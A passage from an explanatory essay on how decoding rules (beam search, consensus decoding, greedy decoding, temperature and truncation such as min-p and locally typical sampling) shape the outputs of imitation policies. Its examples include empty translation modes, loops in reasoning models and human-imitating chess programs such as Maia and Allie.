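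If this is right, bad modes should be common in tasks with many acceptable answers and rare in tasks with few. Stahlberg and colleagues compared translation with grammar correction, using the same network architecture for both, and their results support this. Translation scores peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply, while grammar scores levelled off at a beam width of around 10. With beam widths above 10, beam search found the mode of every grammar correction. For translation, it still missed more than 20 per cent of the modes at a beam width of 500.

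So neither the architecture nor maximum likelihood training makes the mode bad on its own. But the comparison doesn't rule out a fault in the model. If a grammar model wrongly gave a blank output a probability of 1 in 1,000, nobody searching for its mode would notice, because the best correction has 40 per cent of the probability on average. In a translation model with the same fault, the blank may well be the mode. Uncertainty determines how much misplaced probability a task can tolerate, but it doesn't explain why the model misplaced it.

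Yoshida and colleagues ran exact searches for the most probable response on several models, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and two versions of it tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco. LLaMA's most probable response was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 instructions, compared with 16 per cent for Alpaca and 7.7 per cent for Guanaco. One would expect the lower rates after training on data in which every request gets a reply. When LLaMA's most probable response was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer.

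Their translation model gave the clearest evidence about the cause. As sentences got longer, the model assigned the empty output a lower probability, yet the empty output was more often the mode because the probability of each good translation fell faster. This fits the explanation that the number of good answers is the main cause of empty modes.

They also searched for the most probable output of a given length, which rules out an empty output. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable output overall was empty, at about 1 in 2,700. The most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at about 1 in 15,000. When the required length was long enough for a sentence, nearly all of the most probable outputs were fluent. Exact search takes so much computation that they tested only up to 12 tokens, so the results provide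 little evidence about long documents.

Stahlberg and Byrne had seen something similar. On the part of their test set where the search finished in time, exact search restricted to translations as long as the human one scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for beam search. Requiring only that translations be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence worked less well, because many were barely longer than that. Similarly, if the application-processing agent could quit at any step, forbidding it to quit at the first would make quitting at the second the next candidate for the most probable sequence.

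LLaMA had other bad modes, such as repeating the prompt, which a length requirement does not exclude. Yoshida and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to steer beam search towards outputs that a separate quality model rated highly. Human judges preferred the steered output 55 per cent of the time and ordinary beam search 30.5 per cent. This is weaker evidence about LLaMA's hidden modes, because the classifier selected for general quality as well as screening out failures.

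Excluding degenerate outputs improves the most probable output but doesn't make it typical. If we forbid the application-processing agent to quit, its most probable run takes the best option at all nine steps. Only 4 per cent of working runs do that, and working runs depart from the best option 2.7 times on average.

### Whether newer models still loop

Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering still loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token passage at least 20 times. Every reasoning model they tested looped at low temperature. Among the Qwen models, the smallest looped in 76 per cent of responses and the largest in 37 per cent.

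Some of these models are students, trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger teacher model. Under greedy decoding, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its responses, and its teacher in 4 per cent. If the student had learned the teacher's probabilities exactly, the two would have looped equally often. This is the strongest evidence that faulty learning is a cause of degenerate output, because here the researchers could run both teacher and student under the same decoding rule.

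Pipis and colleagues also show how such a fault can arise even when the student is as likely to go backwards as the teacher is. Suppose a teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and starts over with probability 0.3. If the student can't learn which of five possible next steps is correct in each situation, maximum likelihood training divides the 0.7 equally among them, giving each 0.14, while starting over keeps its 0.3. With greedy decoding, the teacher always moves forward, but the student always starts over.

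An agent trained on a skilled worker's records could get stuck rereading a file in the same way, because rereading is easier to predict than the worker's next decision. With plain sampling, the student would restart 30 per cent of the time, as often as the teacher, but it would still not be competent, because it would take the correct step only 14 per cent of the time. In the experiments on real models, raising the temperature largely stopped the loops, but the students' answers stayed longer than the teacher's.

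Three papers from 2026 report similar repetition in other models. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* documents loops in models with up to 31 billion parameters. *Circular Reasoning* describes loops in which a model repeats the same argument in different words, so filters for repeated phrases miss them. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, a study of models with some of their parameters removed, the probability of a repeated sentence quickly approached 1, much as in GPT-2.

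Researchers still disagree about what causes loops. Some blame repetition in the training text, and others blame circuits that form inside the network. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that the experiments behind these causal claims each cover only a few models, which the experimenters trained themselves.

Penalising words that have already appeared is the obvious remedy for repetition, but it has side effects. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a strong penalty made 22 of 30 samples for one programming task run to the length limit with worsening syntax. It also turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found that the same internal features were active in endless loops and in harmless repetition, so suppressing them to stop the loops could damage the harmless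 repetition too. This could make an agent worse at imitating people, who also repeat themselves.

Wider beams have not helped with reasoning either. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models on mathematics and science questions and found that widening the beam either lowered accuracy or made no difference. For two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply beyond two candidates. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) found no benefit at any width from beam search guided by the probabilities of three 7-billion-parameter models. They argue that when scores are noisy, comparing more candidates makes it more likely that the highest-scoring one was overrated. Both studies measured whether answers were correct, not whether they resembled what people would write, so they add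 evidence only about quality.

Translation is an exception. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that large language models produced consistently better translations with a beam of five than with truncated sampling at a temperature of 0.7. A narrow beam also worked best in the older translation studies.

It seems to be unknown whether the largest current models have empty modes. No one appears to have run an exact search on a model much larger than LLaMA-7B since the 2023 work. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that such a search would be difficult because finding the most probable complete sequence can be computationally hard even when each next-token probability is easy to compute. The question is also somewhat less urgent in practice because, according to Aboulalaâ, beam search had disappeared from conversational systems by 2026. However, *Beyond Tokens*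 (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes greedy decoding as still widely used.

### Choosing by consensus

Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces the most probable output with the one that most resembles the others. The builder draws S samples y₁, …, y_S from the model and chooses a measure of similarity u. The rule then returns the candidate h with the highest average similarity to the samples:

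chosen output = the h that maximises (1/S) × the sum over all samples s of u(yₛ, h)

The candidates are usually the samples themselves. If u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and every possible output is a candidate, the rule returns the mode. If u gives partial credit for similarity, similar outputs raise each other's scores, which protects against blank outputs. An empty translation may appear once among 1,000 samples, as often as each good one, but it scores badly because it resembles none of them.

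Eikema and Aziz tested the rule using 30 samples per sentence and METEOR to measure similarity. It averaged 26.0 on the Nepali and Sinhala test sentences, compared with 24.3 for beam search and 21.8 for single samples. On German it scored 34.4, below beam search at 37.1 but well above single samples at 23.6. They used METEOR both to choose the rule's translations and to score every method, which somewhat favours the rule. The results still show that the samples contained good translations, and that the model's probabilities as a whole could help find them when its mode could not.

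A consensus choice can be unrepresentative. The clerk from the previous section checks each form with probability 0.9, so two typical batches of 100 forms agree on about 82 of them. A batch with no skips agrees with a typical batch on 90 forms, more than any other batch does. If a builder measures similarity by the number of forms on which two batches agree, and the consensus rule can consider every possible batch, it returns the one in which the clerk checks everything, which is again the mode. If the rule has to choose among 30 samples, it usually picks one with unusually few skips, around four or five. Comparing batches by their total number of skips would instead favour a batch with about ten.

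The right similarity measure can also correct a mistake of the mode. In the customer support example, the mode was the escalation. If the builder counts two replies as similar when they take the same action, the refund has the higher average similarity, 0.6 against 0.4 for the escalation. But the agent will then give a refund to practically every customer, when the workers gave one to 60 in 100. Consensus decoding can find a good single answer to represent the group, but it removes the disagreement within the group.

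The rule may also favour bland wording. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) applied it to lists of beam search candidates. Scores that count shared words and phrases improved most with ten candidates, while a score designed to capture meaning peaked at three. The paper interprets this as the consensus drifting towards safe, common phrasing as the pool grows. The differences were small, and the rule's similarity measure compared surface wording, so a measure based on meaning might not have the same effect.

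## What happens when an agent always takes the most common action

Greedy decoding takes the most probable action at every step. Under a well-fitted policy, this is the action that the largest group of demonstrators would take, so greedy decoding amounts to a vote at each step, whereas consensus decoding is a vote among complete outputs. Chess is a good place to measure the effect because players have ratings based on their wins and losses, their mistakes can be identified by programs that play much better than any person, and the website Lichess has published billions of their games.

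### Maia and its committee of players

Maia is a family of chess programs that imitate people of a given strength. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020) used the same network design as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, but trained Maia on Lichess games between people. They made nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from the 1100s to the 1900s. The average Lichess rating at the time was 1525, and one player in ten was above 2000.

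The usual way to bring a chess program down to a human level is to limit how many moves ahead it looks. This makes Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, easier to beat but no more humanlike. In tests, stronger versions of Stockfish predicted people's moves better than weaker versions did, even when the people were weak players. Each Maia model, by contrast, predicted best for players rated near those it had trained on.

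According to its makers, Maia also plays better than the people it imitates. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out. They say that Maia makes the "average" move, though "most common" would be more exact. The project's instructions, copied on Ecosyste.ms, tell users to turn off search. With search off, the program plays the move its policy ranks highest.

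The vast majority of positions in real games occur only once, according to CSSLab (2020), the Toronto research group behind Maia, so for most of a game there are no other players' moves to count. The policy has to estimate from similar positions what other players would have done.

Three versions of Maia play as bots on Lichess, and their ratings there only partly support the claim that Maia outplays its demonstrators. In May 2024, the bot trained on players rated in the 1100s was rated 1513 in rapid games, which give each player about ten minutes. A month later, the bot trained on the 1500s was rated 1662, and the one trained on the 1900s was rated 1751. In blitz, a faster format, the 1900s bot was rated 1686 in April 2026.

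The weakest bot therefore plays about 400 points above its training level, while the strongest plays 150 to 200 points below. The players they were trained to imitate were 800 points apart, but the bots are less than 240 points apart in rapid games. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the blogger jk_182 found an even smaller difference on 20,552 chess puzzles. The three versions performed at 1411, 1434 and 1435, judged by the first move of each solution. They chose the same move in most positions.

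Repetition may hold the bots' ratings down, because anyone who finds a way to beat one can use it again. One player on a Lichess forum complained of getting the same openings every time, and sometimes nearly the same game.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

Greedy decoding removes some of the demonstrators' errors but makes others every time the same situation arises. Suppose a game has 40 decisions, and at each one a person chooses the sound move with probability 0.6 and each of eight different errors with probability 0.05. That person makes 16 errors per game on average and plays an error-free game about once in 750 million. Greedy decoding plays every game without error, because no single error is as common as the sound move.

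Suppose that at each of 40 decisions, a person has a 0.55 probability of making one tempting error and a 0.45 probability of making the sound move. The person errs 22 times on average, but an agent using greedy decoding errs all 40 times.

| Average errors in 40 decisions | Plain sampling | Temperature 1/2 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound move 0.6, eight errors at 0.05 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
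| Sound move 0.45, one error at 0.55 | 22 | 24 | 40 |

Lowering the temperature to 1/2 already removes most of the scattered errors and adds only two shared ones. A builder who lowers the temperature a little may therefore see the agent improve and not notice the shared errors until the temperature is close to zero.

With greedy decoding, an agent errs only where one particular error is more common than the sound move, regardless of how often people err overall. If the sound move had probability 0.2 and sixteen different errors had probability 0.05 each, people would err 80% of the time, but the agent would always choose the sound move.

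Real games contain both kinds of decision. If people make scattered errors at 20 of the 40 decisions and share a common error at the other 20, a person makes 8 + 11 = 19 errors on average and greedy decoding makes 20. The agent could have about the right rating and still be a poor imitation, since it errs at every decision with a shared error and at none of the others.

Anderson and colleagues, who built Maia, describe a position in which many players make the same mistake, a tempting but wrong pawn move. The versions of Maia for different ratings predict that players stop making it at a rating of around 1500. Real players presumably make it less often as they gradually improve. But under greedy decoding, where each version always plays its most probable move, the versions below that level play the wrong move every time and the versions above it never do.

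They also report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25 per cent of the time. By Maia's estimate, then, more than a quarter of these blunders are the most common move in the position, so greedy Maia would have made them too. In the other cases it would have played a different move, though not necessarily a good one.

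Shared errors could also explain why the three versions did so similarly on puzzles. If most players rated in the 1100s and most rated in the 1900s choose the same wrong answer, both versions will choose it too. But many puzzles require looking several moves ahead, which Maia doesn't do, so the test can't separate errors that people share from errors caused by the program's limits.

Most tasks have no equivalent of Stockfish to identify errors, but a builder can collect situations that several demonstrators faced and ask an expert whether the most common response was sound. If most trainee clerks misread the same clause on a form, a greedy agent trained on their work will misread it every time.

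### Why plain sampling cannot beat the best demonstrator

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the idea of a committee into theorems. They suppose that k experts produced the training data, and that each expert was equally likely to supply the move in any position. With unlimited data, a policy trained by maximum likelihood learns the average of the experts' probabilities, which is called a mixture:

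f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × the sum over all experts i of fᵢ(y | x)

Here x is a position, y is a move and fᵢ is the policy of expert i. A policy's expected reward in a position is the sum of each move's reward times its probability. Since f̄ averages the experts' probabilities, its expected reward is the average of theirs, so plain sampling from f̄ never beats the best expert.

The result assumes that every expert is equally likely to appear in every position. If each expert supplied moves mainly for positions they understood, the policy could combine their strengths and beat all of them even with plain sampling. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues leave that case to future work. They also score each decision separately, whereas the outcome of a chess game depends on the whole sequence.

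Greedy decoding is not bound by the limit because it does not preserve the average. Suppose three players each know the best move in a different third of all positions and choose at random among ten legal moves elsewhere. Each player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. In any position, one player gives the best move probability 1 and the other two give it 0.1, so averaging the three gives it a probability of 0.4. Every other move has about 0.07. Sampling from this average finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, the same as each player, while greedy decoding finds it every time.

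This works even though two of the three players are guessing in every position, because their guesses don't favour any particular wrong move. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call low-temperature sampling a majority vote, but a move can win without a majority if it has more support than any other. They prove that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if greedy decoding does.

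The theorem can also apply to a single demonstrator. If a player knows the best move but sometimes picks one at random, a greedy copy will outplay that person, because always taking the most common move amounts to a vote among the player's own good and bad choices.

### The ChessFormer experiments

To test the theory, the researchers trained chess models called ChessFormers, each with 50 million parameters, to continue the written record of a game one character at a time. The models received no board positions, player ratings or rules. The data came from about a billion Lichess games played in 2023. The researchers trained a separate model on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500.

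Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, 100 at each of three difficulty settings. The researchers had estimated Stockfish's Lichess ratings at those settings from several hundred games against the Maia bots. A model lost the game if it produced no legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always takes its most probable action, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though another passage in the paper puts the first closer to 1450. They surpassed their demonstrators only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

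These ratings are indirect, since the models never played people and Stockfish's own ratings came from games against bots. But the 95 per cent margins on Stockfish's ratings were 45 to 59 points, far too small to explain a gain of about 500. The vote was over characters, not moves. A piece with several popular destinations can therefore win the vote on the first character even if another piece has the most popular single move, just as the refund with ten wordings beat the escalation under greedy decoding.

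The gain came mostly from a minority of positions. The researchers took 100 games that the 1000 model had played at temperature 0.001 and sampled 100 alternative moves at temperature 1 for each position where it had moved. Stockfish estimated that the low-temperature move raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and if players blunder in different ways, choosing the most common move removes the blunders.

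Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed to improve on its players because its data were not diverse enough. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player with such errors. To check, they measured the entropy of people's moves in positions with more than 100 recorded choices. Entropy was highest in the games of players rated up to 1000 and lowest in the games of players rated up to 1500.

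That is weak evidence for their explanation. Entropy rises when players split between two good openings as well as when they make scattered errors. The measurement also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely recur. A simpler explanation is that models of this size, playing without a board, can't get much beyond 1500 whatever data they learn from. Training a larger model on the same players' games would help distinguish the two explanations.

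A simulation in the same paper gives more direct evidence for the role of diversity, because the researchers could control the errors. They gave five artificial experts different random distortions of a correct rule for sorting data into ten classes, then trained a model on the experts' answers. The model beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. The distortions were independent, with no errors deliberately shared between experts, so the simulation shows how the vote helps but doesn't test how shared errors could make it harmful.

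### Allie's games against people

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model meant to play evenly against people at every level, winning about half its games. ChessFormer, by contrast, was meant to test whether a model could beat its demonstrators. Allie was trained on 91 million Lichess blitz games. It takes the moves so far and both players' ratings, then predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it and who will win. Resigning counts as a move, so Allie can also give up as people do.

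Four versions of Allie, along with Maia, played 7,483 test games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The opponents were grouped into 200-point rating bands. In each band, the skill gap is the difference between the opponents' average rating and the rating implied by the program's results.

| System | Average skill gap | Largest skill gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
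|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, version nearest the opponent's rating | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, plain sampling | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, greedy decoding | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Greedy decoding had by far the largest average gap, but the comparison is not quite fair because greedy Allie was told to play like a 2500-rated player against everyone, while the sampling version was given its opponent's rating. Greedy Allie's performance of 1799 against 1100-rated players therefore reflects that instruction as well as the decoding rule.

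Games against opponents rated about 2500 give the better comparison, because the two versions had roughly the same instruction in them. Greedy decoding performed 124 points better than plain sampling, making up about a third of sampling's 364-point shortfall. This suggests that scattered errors cause part of the shortfall but not most of it. Greedy Allie still lost 75 per cent of its games against players above 2400.

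Maia's results also cast doubt on the low rating of its strongest bot. Maia performed at 2138 against 2500-rated opponents, even though no version had trained on players rated above the 1900s. A player rated 1686, the bot's blitz rating, would have done much worse. Perhaps regular opponents have learned to exploit the public bot, or strong players took the study's games less seriously. In either case, a bot's public rating is a poor measure of how its policy compares with the demonstrators.

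### Why search helps against strong players

If Allie's probabilities were exactly right, plain sampling would play as well as the people it imitates. It plays worse than strong players, so the problem must lie mainly in the policy. A strong player may reject a natural-looking capture after working out that it loses three moves later. A policy that can't do this calculation gives the capture about the same probability as similar captures in its data, and sampling sometimes selects it. The student models in the previous section had the same trouble when they could not tell which of five steps was correct.

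A small error in the policy's move probabilities matters over a whole game. Suppose a strong player makes a losing move 0.5 per cent of the time, but the policy gives losing moves a total probability of 2 per cent. Over 40 moves, the player blunders at least once in 18 per cent of games, and an agent that samples from the policy does so in 55 per cent. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable move, helps if the losing moves are all rare, but it plays a losing move wherever the policy ranks one first.

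Search can correct the policy in both cases. Allie uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and shifts its choice towards moves that lead to promising positions. Beam search, by contrast, looks for probable sequences whether or not they lead to a win. Allie's search relies on the model's own predictions of who will win, which it learned only from human games.

The fixed version explores 50 continuations before each move. The adaptive version also averages 50, but varies the number in proportion to how long it predicts a person would think. Against 2500-rated players, the adaptive version performed 210 points better than the fixed one and came within 28 points of the players' level.

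Search did not help against 1100-rated players, where plain sampling came within 34 points of its opponents and adaptive search was 96 points too strong. Beginners miss many things that a short search finds, so plain sampling was more representative of play at that level.

Adaptive search raised Allie's level against 2500-rated players by almost 400 points, but it barely changed how often Allie's top choice matched the human move, which was 55.7 per cent without search and 55.9 per cent with it. As with ChessFormer, a few decisions have a large effect on who wins.

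### Newer chess models

A better policy can match people's moves more often without search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, whose top choice matches the human move in 57.1 per cent of positions from Allie's test set. Maia-3 has 79 million parameters, compared with Allie's 355 million. (Its architecture, also called Chessformer, is unrelated to the ChessFormer models above.) Maia-3 treats each square of the board as a separate input and also receives the previous seven positions. These extra positions improved its predictions substantially, although the rules of chess make most of that history irrelevant to finding the best move. People follow plans, so their earlier moves help to predict their next one.

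Maia-3 still has trouble predicting the moves of the very best players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) took Maia-3's 16 most probable moves in each position, added Stockfish's evaluations of them, and trained a small network to adjust the probabilities. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. The improvement was greatest where Maia-3's most probable move failed tactically and the player avoided it, as one would expect if the players were calculating.

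For players rated 2500 to 2800, Matilda reduced the average surprisal of their moves by less than 1 per cent. Calculation may still matter a lot at that level, because Carlson supplied Stockfish's evaluations there only for rapid games, a small part of the data. The design is still useful for building a representative agent, because Matilda learns from human games how much weight people give to what a search would find, whereas Allie's search pushes its choice towards winning. A builder can then sample from Matilda's corrected probabilities.

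Which policy is better can also depend on whether the builder intends to sample from it. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, built a chess model that takes written instructions about the opening or the player's strength. They trained a second version, UniMaia-Aux, to also predict the outcome of the game and the time taken over each move. For each model, they reported how often its top move matched the human move and the average probability it gave to the human move. That average is also how often a move sampled from the model, without adjusting the probabilities, would match the human move.

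| Model, tested on Allie's blitz benchmark | Greedy match | Plain-sampling match |
|---|---|---|
| UniMaia | 55.5% | 42.2% |
| UniMaia-Aux | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Allie | 56.4% | 44.1% |

UniMaia does better than UniMaia-Aux when both always choose their most probable move, and worse when both sample. The differences are small, and Siu and Istead tested the models only on recorded games, so nobody knows whether human opponents would notice them. But a builder who compares policies only by their top moves could choose the wrong one for an agent that samples.

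## Choosing a sampling rule for each action

If an imitation policy gives each action exactly the probability with which the demonstrators take it, plain sampling is representative and any other rule distorts their behaviour. Small distortions add up over a run. If a rule removes actions that together hold 5 per cent of the probability at every step, the agent can never produce 99.4 per cent of the demonstrators' 100-step runs, because those runs contain at least one removed action.

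Real policies are not exact, and they have the least data on rare actions. Most neural policies compute their probabilities with a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers that add up to one. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) points out that a softmax gives every option some probability. The policy therefore cannot rule out even an absurd action.

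### Bad actions and rare actions

Suppose a driving policy has a 0.1 per cent chance at each step of taking an action no demonstrator would take, such as steering onto the pavement. The chance of avoiding all such actions over a run of 500 steps is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61 per cent, so 39 per cent of runs contain at least one. Truncation can prevent this by removing the least probable actions.

Cutting rare actions can also remove things people do. If drivers slow down to let another car in at 2 per cent of steps, they do so at least once in 87 per cent of 100-step runs, but an agent whose sampling rule cuts that action never does. An agent using plain sampling would steer onto the pavement in about 10 per cent of such runs. Plain sampling therefore goes wrong in fewer runs, but steering onto the pavement once may matter more than any number of failures to let a car in. If the rare action were a safeguard,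 such as a clerk's call to a supervisor, cutting it could be more dangerous than plain sampling.

An action that is rare overall may be common in the situation that calls for it. Drivers seldom brake hard, but when a child runs into the road, hard braking is the most probable action, so truncation keeps it. The useful actions that truncation removes are those that people take at random, such as spot checks, and those whose cause the policy cannot observe. Suppose hard braking has a probability of 0.02 per cent because the policy's camera misses its cause, while a pointless swerve has a probability of 0.05 per cent. A cut-off based on probability alone cannot remove the swerve without also removing the braking.

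A builder can estimate the downside of truncation by counting how often the rule would have removed the action the person took in recorded runs that the policy did not train on. The benefit is harder to measure, because someone has to look through sampled runs and judge which actions no demonstrator would take.

### Five rules applied to one decision

Suppose support workers answer a complaint about a late parcel in one of five ways. Half apologise, 20 per cent offer a voucher, 15 per cent trace the parcel, 10 per cent give a refund and 5 per cent escalate the case. Suppose also that a policy has learned these probabilities exactly.

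Temperature scaling at T = 1/2 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The squares add up to 0.325, so the apology gets 0.25/0.325, or 77 per cent. No option disappears, but escalation falls from one case in 20 to one in 130.

The other four rules are forms of truncation. Each keeps some of the options, removes the rest, and divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to one.

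Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable options. The number stays the same whether one option is sensible or fifty are.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, adds up the options' probabilities, starting with the most probable, until the total reaches a threshold. It keeps only the options included in that total. With a threshold of 0.8, the total is 0.5 after the apology, 0.7 after the voucher and 0.85 after the trace, so it keeps those three.

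*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p sampling, which multiplies the highest probability by a base value to set a cut-off and keeps every option at or above it. With a base of 0.15, the cut-off is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, which removes only escalation. If the apology's probability were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cut-off would rise to 0.135.

Locally typical sampling compares each option's surprisal with the entropy of the decision, which here is 1.92 bits.

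| Response | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Distance from entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologise | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Offer a voucher | 0.20 | 2.32 | 0.40 |
| Trace the parcel | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.81 |
| Refund | 0.10 | 3.32 | 1.40 |
| Escalate | 0.05 | 4.32 | 2.40 |

It then lists the options from smallest to largest distance and, like nucleus sampling, adds up their probabilities until the total reaches a threshold. The order here is voucher, trace, apology, refund, escalation. With a threshold of 0.3, it keeps only the voucher and the trace, whose probabilities total 0.35, so the agent never apologises, although the workers did so half the time. With a threshold of 0.8, it also includes the apology and keeps the same three options as nucleus sampling.

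| Rule | Apologise | Voucher | Trace | Refund | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 50% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Temperature 1/2 | 77% | 12% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Temperature 2 | 34% | 21% | 19% | 15% | 11% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 59% | 24% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Min-p, base 0.15 | 53% | 21% | 16% | 11% | 0% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.8 | 59% | 24% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Locally typical, threshold 0.8 | 59% | 24% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
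| Nucleus, threshold 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Locally typical, threshold 0.3 | 0% | 57% | 43% | 0% | 0% |

A builder can work out in advance which actions a truncation rule might drop. Nucleus and locally typical sampling both keep adding options until their total probability reaches the threshold. Neither can drop an action with probability above 1 minus the threshold, because the remaining options could not add up to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, both rules keep every action with a probability above 5 per cent. At 0.2, locally typical sampling can drop an action that people take nearly 80 per cent of the time.

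To guarantee keeping an action that people take 2 per cent of the time, a builder needs a nucleus threshold above 0.98, a top-k value of at least 50, or a min-p base of no more than 0.02. These settings are looser than those commonly used for text. For example, Nguyen and colleagues recommend a min-p base of 0.05 to 0.1 and compare min-p with a nucleus threshold of 0.9.

When a builder combines truncation with a temperature other than 1, the order matters. Min-p with a base of 0.1 removes every option less than a tenth as probable as the top one if it is applied first. If it is applied after a temperature of 3, which flattens the probabilities, it removes only options that were originally less than a thousandth as probable as the top one (0.1³).

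### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues report that min-p improves the quality and variety of text, especially at high temperatures. Among other tests, they measured the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open language model, on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and graduate-level science questions from GPQA.

| Rule | Mathematics, T = 1 | Mathematics, T = 1.5 | Science, T = 1 | Science, T = 2 |
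|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 17.5% | 0.0% | 22.8% | 5.8% |
| Nucleus | 27.7% | 0.7% | 25.0% | 6.5% |
| Min-p | 30.9% | 18.4% | 25.9% | 26.3% |

The first column is good evidence that improbable tokens reduce accuracy, since either form of truncation raised it by at least ten points over plain sampling. The science scores are less impressive than they look, because each question has four possible answers and guessing would score 25 per cent. At T = 2, min-p only kept the model at about that level, while the other rules fell below it.

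Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Turning Down the Heat*, reanalysed the evidence and concluded that it does not show min-p to be better. In the original study, people rated stories for quality and diversity, but the analysis left out the ratings of plain sampling, a third of the data, and pooled all the settings into one test. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with plain and nucleus sampling separately, on each measure at each of three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

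They also ran the mathematics benchmark on nine models, each with and without further training to follow instructions, at 31 temperatures. When they tried the same number of settings for each rule and compared the best results, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. With a different prompt format, min-p did better on 2 of 12 models. In another of the original tests, where a language model judged the writing, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as nucleus sampling and ten times as much as sampling with temperature alone.

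The two sides disagree partly about what makes a comparison fair. Nguyen and colleagues compare rules at the same temperature because users often fix the temperature first. Schaeffer and colleagues compare each rule at its best, and point out that min-p's advantage appears mainly at temperatures where every rule does worse than it could. Nguyen and colleagues have since added the missing ratings and a second human study, and maintain their conclusions, citing other developers who reproduced the gains at medium and high temperatures. Both sides can be right, because min-p limits the damage from a high temperature, but a builder can usually avoid that damage by choosing a lower one.

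The natural temperature for an agent that should represent people is 1, where ratings for plain sampling and min-p hardly differ. Stories from Llama 3 70B averaged 7.96 on a ten-point quality scale with plain sampling and 8.02 with min-p, with standard errors of nearly 0.2. None of these tests measured whether the outputs occurred as often as people would produce them.

In a blog post, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), Schaeffer describes a doctoral student who spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to feel that all sampling methods perform about the same and that selective reporting could make any of them win. That is one person's impression, but it is a reason to check how much tuning a new rule's competitors received. One such rule is the truncation rule that Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Min-k Sampling*. They report that it keeps working at extreme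 temperatures where rules based on probability fail.

### The argument for locally typical sampling

Meister and colleagues have a theory of why locally typical sampling should sound human. They argue that people use language to pass on information efficiently without being misunderstood. A very predictable word gives the listener almost no information, and a very surprising one risks confusion, so speakers tend to avoid both. A good sentence keeps this balance throughout, rather than following a bizarre first half with an especially predictable second half. They therefore propose that each word people choose should have a surprisal close to the entropy at that point. This would also explain why highly probable text is dull, and why a model assigns a higher probability to a repeated phrase each time it recurs in a loop.

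To test the proposal, they trained models on three kinds of text and measured the difference between surprisal and entropy at each human-written token. The distribution of these differences had a sharp peak near zero.

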